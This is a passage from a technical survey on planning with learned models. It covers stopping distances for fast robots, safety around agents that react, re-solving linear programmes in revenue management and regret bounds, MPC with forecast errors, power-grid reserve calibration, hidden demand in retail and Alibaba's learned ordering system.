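The models predicted rewards less reliably. With 10 steps, predicted returns exceeded actual returns by an average of 2.05 to 2.19, depending on the planner, and with 30 steps the gap grew to 2.41 to 2.56. Part of this overestimate is by design, because the value network learned to estimate the better outcomes in the data. The optimiser overestimated returns no more than planners that only sample. This suggests that following gradients did not add to model exploitation in this case, although all the planners may exploit the model to some extent.

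In the main comparison, with results from the two world models pooled, the optimiser broke a limit in 21 percent of episodes. Two sampling planners given the same computing time each did so in 25 percent. This difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared across all six models with a ten-step horizon. The choice of planner therefore mattered less than the margin and the missing fallback.

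### Replanning rate and stopping distance

The robot in this simulation waits for its planner, but a flying quadrotor keeps moving. Suppose an obstacle appears just after the controller has taken a measurement. The controller notices it at the next measurement, after a time T, and needs a further time c to compute a response. At speed v and braking deceleration a, the robot needs

> stopping distance = v(T + c) + v²/(2a).

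A quadrotor flying at 7.2 metres per second, the speed on Rao and colleagues' fastest course, needs 2.1 metres for braking alone if it decelerates at 12.5 metres per second squared, the highest acceleration on that course. If each plan starts as soon as the last one is finished, T equals c. The table applies the planning times of four systems to this quadrotor, although only the first system controls a quadrotor.

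| Planning time | Example | Distance before braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | Rao and colleagues | 0.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 108 milliseconds | Crosby and colleagues | 1.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 0.7 seconds | Younger, ten steps | 10.1 m | 12.2 m |
| 16 seconds | V-JEPA 2-AC | 230 m | 232 m |

A quadrotor would hit an obstacle 5 metres ahead in 0.69 seconds. Braking takes 2.1 metres, so the quadrotor can fly for 2.9 metres, or 0.41 seconds, before it has to start braking. The planner must therefore finish each plan within about 0.2 seconds. A real quadrotor needs more room because it has to tilt before it can brake, its sensors add a delay, and it does not follow its plan exactly.

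A fast planner also needs a horizon long enough for the robot to stop. The quadrotor takes 0.58 seconds to brake from 7.2 metres per second, or 12 steps of the 15-step horizon that Rao and colleagues use. Braking from 10 metres per second takes 16 steps, so no plan from that speed could end with the quadrotor hovering, however often the controller replanned.

V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the delay because the arm finishes each movement and stands still while the planner computes the next one. This works only while nothing else moves, since a hand moving at 1 metre per second could cross the workspace during one planning step. A separate brake that checks a distance sensor every 10 milliseconds would reduce the stopping distance to that of the fastest planner. The slow planner could then choose the route, provided stopping is safe.

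### Other agents that react to the robot

Stopping may not be safe if the obstacle also moves, because safety can then depend on how the obstacle reacts. If a second quadrotor approaches head-on at the same speed, a gap of 5 metres closes in 0.35 seconds. If both brake after the 10-millisecond planner's delay, they need 4.4 metres in total and avoid a collision. If only one brakes, the other covers 4.3 metres before the first has stopped, so they collide. Even with a larger gap, the one that braked would end up hovering in the other's path.

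A planner that assumes a fixed path for everyone else ignores how they react to the car. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFER* that this assumption made learning more efficient in earlier work on automated driving, but removed the interactions that matter for safety. Planning for every possible reaction avoids this error, but in dense traffic it may leave the car with no permitted way forward.

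A world model can learn from recorded traffic how other drivers react, but it may confuse cause and effect. Suppose careful drivers pull into a gap only when the car behind is already slowing down. The model may then predict that pulling into a gap makes the car behind slow down, and the planner will choose gaps that no careful driver would use. More data of the same kind would not correct this, as with the tank's records under a single control rule.

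Qu and colleagues therefore stage mistakes in simulation. Partly trained drivers and deliberate disturbances cause near misses and collisions, and an expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken. The world model learns from these recordings to predict the probability of a collision for each candidate plan. The planner subtracts a penalty for this risk from the predicted return, and the system keeps learning from its own driving. In the CARLA driving simulator, the system completed 95 percent of the route on average and outperformed the methods they compared it with.

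The penalty has an upper limit, so a plan with a high enough predicted return can still be chosen despite a high predicted risk. Qu and colleagues also train the model so that harder braking does not raise the predicted risk. This is reasonable when the danger is ahead, but it makes the model less likely to learn that hard braking can cause a collision with a car close behind.

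## Allocation of stock, capacity and power

An airline can run the same loop as the controller of a storage tank. It forecasts future bookings, plans which ones to accept, answers the next few customers, counts the remaining seats and plans again. The state is the number of unsold seats, the learned model is the demand forecast, and the model error is the difference between forecast and actual demand. Shops, power grids and computing centres can allocate their resources in the same way.

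Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, describe the standard version. A request of type j pays r_j and uses a_lj units of resource l. If C_l units of that resource remain and the forecast contains D_j more requests of type j, the controller solves

> maximise Σ_j r_j y_j
>
> subject to Σ_j a_lj y_j ≤ C_l for every resource l, and 0 ≤ y_j ≤ D_j for every type j,

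where y_j is the number of type-j requests it plans to accept. This is a linear programme, because the objective and all constraints are linear, and computers can solve very large ones. The controller can then accept each type-j request with probability y_j/D_j. If it plans to accept 30 of 40 expected requests, it accepts the next one with a probability of 75 percent. After each period it updates C_l and D_j and solves the problem again, which researchers in this field call re-solving.

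### Budgets and duties to serve

A budget limits how much the agent may hand out. An airline can always stay within its budget of seats by checking how many remain and refusing customers when none are left. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (Chen, 2026) models refusal as a "null action" that earns nothing, uses nothing and is always available. Recursive feasibility therefore holds with any forecast, because the agent always has an allowed action, and the only harm from a wrong forecast is lost revenue.

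Under a duty to serve, by contrast, refusing a request is itself a violation. A hospital must have medicine for every patient, and a grid must meet demand at every moment. An early mistake can also make a later violation unavoidable. If deliveries take three days and the hospital ordered too little on Monday, no plan made on Wednesday can fill the shelves on Thursday. The hospital is then like the car that is too close to the wall to stop, and only a reserve built up beforehand could have helped.

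### Sales that no later plan can undo

Even with a budget, some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a seller has 100 units. Many buyers come early and pay 1 each, and a smaller number come later and pay 3 each. The seller forecasts 40 late buyers, so it sells 60 units early and keeps 40. Then 70 late buyers come. The seller earns 60 + 120 = 180, but with a correct forecast it would have sold 30 units early and 70 late, for 30 + 210 = 240.

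Replanning after the early sales cannot recover the missing 60, because the units have already been sold. If the seller corrects its forecast after 30 early sales, it loses nothing. If it does so after 45, it can still earn 210. The value of a new measurement therefore depends on how much stock the seller has already committed.

Underestimating late demand also costs more than overestimating it. Each late buyer the forecast misses costs 2, the difference between the prices, while each predicted late buyer who fails to appear costs 1, because a unit goes unsold. Planning with the average demand may therefore not be best, even when the average is right. Suppose 40 and 70 late buyers are equally likely.

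| Units kept for late buyers | Revenue if 40 come | Revenue if 70 come | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 55 (the average demand) | 165 | 210 | 187.5 |
| 70 | 150 | 240 | 195 |

Keeping one more unit earns 3 if a late buyer comes for it, and selling it early earns 1 for certain. The seller should keep the unit if the probability of that buyer is above one third, so the seller needs to know the distribution of demand as well as the average.

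### Regret and how often to plan again

The usual performance measure is regret. Bumpensanti and Wang define it as the average revenue of a seller who knows all arrivals in advance, minus the average revenue of the policy. In the example with 70 late buyers, the seller earned 60 less than this benchmark. Theorems describe how regret grows with the number of periods T when the initial stock grows in proportion to T.

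Random arrivals cause regret even if the forecast contains the exact arrival rates. If one customer arrives per period on average, the number of customers over 10,000 periods typically differs from 10,000 by about 100. A seller that solves the linear programme only once can have regret that grows like √T, where T is the number of periods. Regret then grows tenfold when the number of periods grows a hundredfold, while revenue grows a hundredfold.

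Re-solving with the remaining stock should reduce this loss but can increase it. According to Bumpensanti and Wang, *Asymptotic Behavior of an Allocation Policy for Revenue Management* (Cooper, 2002) gives an example in which re-solving worsens the performance of booking limits, which cap the number of sales to each type of customer.

Acceptance probabilities can cause the same problem. Suppose one seat remains and there are two days to go. An ordinary customer who pays 1 comes every morning, and a premium customer who pays 5 comes each evening with a probability of one half. The expected premium demand is 1, so the first plan keeps the seat for a premium customer. If none comes on the first evening, the expected premium demand falls to one half. The new linear programme treats this as half a customer and assigns half the seat to each type, so the seller accepts the second morning's customer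 with a probability of one half. From that morning on, the seat earns 1.75 on average, compared with 2.5 under the old plan. If the premium price were only 1.5, re-solving would raise the average from 0.75 to 0.875.

Jasin and Kumar proved in 2012 that re-solving in every period can keep the loss below a constant, however large T becomes. Their proof requires known arrival rates and a nondegenerate linear programme. *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* (2026) explains that the second condition requires the optimal basis to remain optimal after small changes in capacity and expected demand. Roughly, this means such changes don't alter which types the plan accepts fully, partly or not at all.

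Suppose one premium and one ordinary customer arrive per period on average, and there are 1.5 units of stock per period. The plan accepts every premium customer and half of the ordinary ones. If ten fewer premium customers come than expected, the seller accepts ten more ordinary customers later, as it would have done with hindsight. With only 1 unit per period, the linear programme is degenerate because the expected premium demand uses up the stock exactly. The plan accepts no ordinary customers, but any chance shortfall in premium customers makes it accept some.

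Bumpensanti and Wang simulated this degenerate case 1,000 times for each horizon. Re-solving in every period lost less revenue than never re-solving when premium customers paid twice as much as ordinary ones, but more when they paid five times as much. The losses were also large when the stock was only close to the degenerate value, for example 0.95 units per period. They prove that in the worst case the regret of re-solving every period grows like √T, the same rate as never re-solving.

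Their own method re-solves rarely and mostly near the end. For T = 10,000, it re-solves 13 times, first after about 7,850 periods and last about two periods before the end. Re-solving earlier would barely change the plan, and enough time remains after the first re-solve to correct chance deviations. The method also rounds extreme acceptance probabilities. At the start of this run, it rounds those below 10 percent to zero and those above 90 percent to one. The method's regret stays below a constant that doesn't depend on T or the stock, even in degenerate cases.

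However, frequent replanning does not necessarily cause the loss. Vera and Banerjee's method re-solves at every arrival and accepts the customer if the planned acceptance probability is above 50 percent, yet it also achieves bounded regret without the nondegeneracy condition. How the seller turns the plan into decisions matters as much as the replanning schedule.

### What a wrong demand forecast costs

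These constant bounds assume that the seller knows the arrival rates. *Online Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Based Non-stationarity* (2020) proves a limit for sellers with an inaccurate forecast. For every algorithm, the worst-case regret is at least of the order

> max{√T, W_T},

where W_T adds up the distances between the forecast and actual distributions over all periods. The paper measures each distance by how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the forecast is off by a fixed amount in every period, W_T grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per period doesn't shrink however often the seller replans. If the error shrinks like 1/√t, W_T grows only like √T.

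*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) finds a similar effect for a seller that sets prices using an inexact initial estimate. A fixed remaining error leaves a loss proportional to T.

Learning during the sale can remove such errors. According to *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), earlier re-solving methods that also learn demand have losses that grow like ln T, so the loss only doubles when T rises from a thousand to a million. Learning helps only if early customers provide information about later ones. In the example with 100 units, counting the buyers who pay 1 may not help predict how many will later pay 3.

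### Errors that fade and errors that stay

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, show when this does little harm. They compare MPC that uses inexact forecasts with a controller that knows the whole future. Let P(τ) be the sum of the squared errors of all forecasts made τ steps ahead, and let k be the horizon. For linear systems without constraints, the extra cost is at most of the order

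> √(T·E + λ^(2k) T²) + E, where E = P(0) + λP(1) + … + λ^(k−1) P(k−1),

and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the system. With λ = 0.5, a squared error in a forecast ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as one in the current step. The term with λ^(2k) is the price of ignoring everything beyond the horizon. If every forecast is off by the same small ε, the bound still grows in proportion to εT, so distant errors fade but a permanent error remains costly.

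The proof first bounds how far a forecast error can move the next action from the best action in the same state. It then shows that the effects of these mistakes on later states die out instead of accumulating. This requires a controllable system and smooth, strongly convex costs. If only the disturbances, such as demand on a warehouse, are uncertain, the forecast errors can be any size. If the forecast also covers the system's dynamics, the errors must stay below a threshold.

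For nonlinear systems with constraints, each plan must also end close to the path that a controller with perfect foresight would take. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to ensure because the path is usually unknown. Their theorem bounds the cost but does not guarantee that a plan will exist.

Two inventory examples in the paper show how much the constraints matter. In both, the stock x, measured from its normal level, follows x⁺ = x + u and must stay between −1 and 1. In the first, the controller may lower the stock by at most 0.8 per step but may raise it by any amount that keeps it within those bounds. If the stage cost is smooth and strongly convex in the stock, the effect of changing the forecast or the required final stock fades exponentially with distance in time from the change.

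In the second case, both increases and decreases are limited to 0.8, and the target alternates between 0.8 and −0.8. The best plan swings between 0.4 and −0.4, using almost the full allowed change at every step. Raising the required final stock by a small ε now raises the stock by ε at every step, including the first, because the controller has no spare capacity to absorb the change later. With a ten-step plan, this holds for ε up to about 0.04.

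The stock of 100 units is a more extreme case because nobody can replenish it. A forecast error about late buyers costs the same whether they arrive in two weeks or twenty. By contrast, nominal MPC has strong stability for some stocks that can be replenished.

### When an allocation changes later rewards

In the results on re-solving so far, accepting a customer uses up stock but has no other effect on the future. Computing capacity is different because an overloaded cluster slows down, so later tasks take longer. Chen studies a provider that decides which AI model to use for each request and where to run it, within daily budgets for tokens and running time. Each decision affects the load on the clusters, which affects service quality and the resources that later requests use.

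In this setting, re-solving in every round can be much worse than re-solving rarely. If the linear programme has a single optimum but is degenerate, and the best plan's states can all be reached from one another, the worst-case regret grows like √T with infrequent re-solving but can grow like T with re-solving in every round, which means losing a fixed share of the achievable reward. Without degeneracy, both methods have bounded regret.

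Chen's counterexamples suggest how this happens. Suppose a plan accepts a profitable job that overloads a cluster, then leaves the cluster idle until it recovers. Once the job has begun, the controller re-solves with a slightly different budget. The new optimal plan may include no such jobs, so it never overloads the cluster and has no instruction to let it recover. The cluster may then stay slow. A controller that keeps the first plan for longer completes the sequence that made the job worthwhile. It still observes the load in every round, because the plan assigns actions to each possible state.

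The null action keeps the provider within its budget throughout, although even refusing a request can change the state of the clusters. In Chen's experiments, rounding extreme probabilities greatly reduced the loss from re-solving every round, but infrequent re-solving still did better in most cases. If the provider doesn't know the distribution of requests, it must at least know which states the best policy uses, because otherwise every policy has regret proportional to T in some cases.

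### Reserves for a duty to serve

Suppose a hospital expects to use 20 units of a drug per day and never uses more than 25. It orders every morning, and deliveries arrive three mornings later. After each order, the units on hand and on order must last four days, until the next morning's order arrives. The hospital therefore needs 100 units to cover the worst case, which is the forecast of 80 plus a reserve of 20. Each morning it orders as many units as it used the day before, so a plan that avoids a shortage always exists.

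Holding this reserve is constraint tightening, with a margin equal to the error that can build up before a new decision takes effect. As with a tube, the error bound must be correct, and the supplier must be able to deliver stock as fast as the hospital uses it. If the supplier can deliver only 22 units per day while the hospital uses 25, the reserve of 20 units runs out in less than a week.

A home battery can face both kinds of constraint, since it may trade energy but must also supply the house in a power cut. *Residential Battery Pooling Under Backup Commitments* (2026) combines MPC with a minimum charge that the battery must hold after every 15-minute interval. For a four-hour backup promise, the method sets this minimum at the 90th percentile of the energy the house has needed over four hours at that time of day, divided by the discharge efficiency. A battery that never drops below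 this minimum before a power cut can still fall short in about one in ten four-hour cuts, if demand during the cuts resembles demand on the recorded days.

Grid operators schedule reserves to cover the difference between forecast and actual net load, which is demand minus wind and solar power. According to *Curtail Renewables to Enhance Flexibility* (2026), California's grid operator calculates its ramping reserves from quantiles of past forecast errors and updates them daily. *Flexible Ramping Product Procurement in Day-Ahead Markets* (2024) simulated a market with correlated forecast errors and found that a 99 percent reserve rule left less demand unserved than a 95 percent rule but had higher total costs.

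The forecast errors can also change after the operator has fitted its quantiles. Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, tested a correction on data from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid. A learned model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the deviation for each hour of the next day. The method then adjusts the reserve in each direction using

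> α(d+2) = α(d+1) + γ(α* − M(d)),

where M(d) is the share of hours on day d in which the reserve was too small, α* is the target of 5 percent, and γ is 0.005. A smaller α leads to a larger reserve. If the reserve falls short in 6 of 24 hours, α decreases by 0.1 percentage points. The result affects the reserve only two days later, because the operator must schedule the next day's reserve before the current day ends.

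The researchers replayed the years 2024 and 2025 in order, using only information available at each scheduling time.

| Method | Hours with too little upward reserve | Hours with too little downward reserve | Average total reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned percentiles alone | 9.27% | 4.95% | 7,535 MW |
| One correction for both directions | about 6.4% | about 3.3% | 8,542 MW |
| A correction for each direction | 4.85% | 4.60% | 8,571 MW |

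The learned percentiles covered only 85.8 percent of hours instead of 90. Correcting the total reserve raised coverage to about 90 percent but left too little upward reserve, which prevents shortages. Correcting upward and downward reserve separately fixed this with almost no additional reserve. Some hours of the day still had shortfalls in one direction up to 8.7 percent of the time. Calibrating each hour separately reduced this maximum to 5.6 percent but required another 200 MW of reserve.

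The accompanying theorem holds for any sequence of forecast errors, but its guarantee is weak over two years. If α starts at its target, the theorem guarantees only that the average miss rate over the 731 test days is within 26 percentage points of 5 percent. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point would take about 53 years. The close match in the table is therefore an empirical result. The proof also allows the reserve to be infinite if α falls below zero, but no grid can provide an infinite reserve.

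The target is an average, so it allows all 438 hours per year with too little upward reserve to fall in one heat wave. A shortfall does not always cause a blackout, because operators have faster corrective measures, but a severe one could force them to cut off customers. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues therefore tested a second method that controls the average size of the shortfall instead of its frequency. It came close to its targets with 5.3 percent less reserve than the uncalibrated method used for comparison.

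### Sales records that hide demand

A shop that sells out records its sales but not the customers who left without buying. Suppose demand for bread is 80 or 120 loaves per day with equal probability, and the bakery bakes as many loaves as it has recently sold on average. If it starts with 100 loaves, it sells 80 or 100, an average of 90. It then bakes 90 and sells 85 on average, and the number continues to fall towards 80. When it bakes 80, it sells all of them every day, so its sales forecast has no error, but it misses an average of 20 sales per day.

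Replanning makes this error worse because each plan limits the data for the next one. The bakery can correct it by treating sales on a sold-out day as a lower limit on demand, or by sometimes baking more than the forecast. It can also estimate demand from the time the bread ran out. If 80 loaves lasted two thirds of the day and customers arrived evenly, demand was 120 loaves.

Hidden demand also makes a new ordering system hard to evaluate. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) notes that demand after a stock-out cannot be observed, although it often determines how policies compare. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day field test of learned ordering at the Chinese retailer JD.com, but leaves out losses from stock-outs because the observed sales depended on the system's own orders. Lower storage costs in such a test could partly result from unrecorded lost sales.

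### Learned ordering at Alibaba

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented applications, a learned ordering system for Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform. As of October 2025, the system controlled all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations that Alibaba manages there. It replaced a mixture of earlier learned systems and planners that forecast demand and then calculated an order.

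The new system doesn't solve a planning problem at each step. A neural network, trained in simulation on past demand, calculates a target stock from recent sales, demand forecasts and other information, and the system orders

> max{target stock − stock on hand and on order, 0}.

The ordering rule includes feedback, since a delivery already on its way reduces the next order. Avoiding stock-outs is part of the training objective, not a hard constraint. Alibaba measures the share of days that end in a stock-out and the turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales.

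In a July 2024 pilot, turnover time fell by 9.53 days and the stock-out rate by 0.83 percent relative to other products. Alibaba had chosen the pilot products because their stock was badly managed, so they had more room to improve than other products.

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. Turnover time was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old methods under the same delivery conditions. Stock-out rates were not distinguishably different. From these results, Alibaba estimates that the system reduces its stock of 5 billion yuan by 350 million, or 7 percent, which saves about 13.3 million yuan per year in capital costs.

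The April comparison has no control group of products still managed by the old methods. Alibaba's historical data also include inferred demand for days when products were out of stock, and errors in that inference could affect both the training and any simulated comparison. Turnover time for imported products in July and August 2025 was 20 percent lower than a year earlier. Xie and colleagues note that this comparison does not control for other changes during the year, but they take it as a sign that performance remained stable when the company retrained the network.
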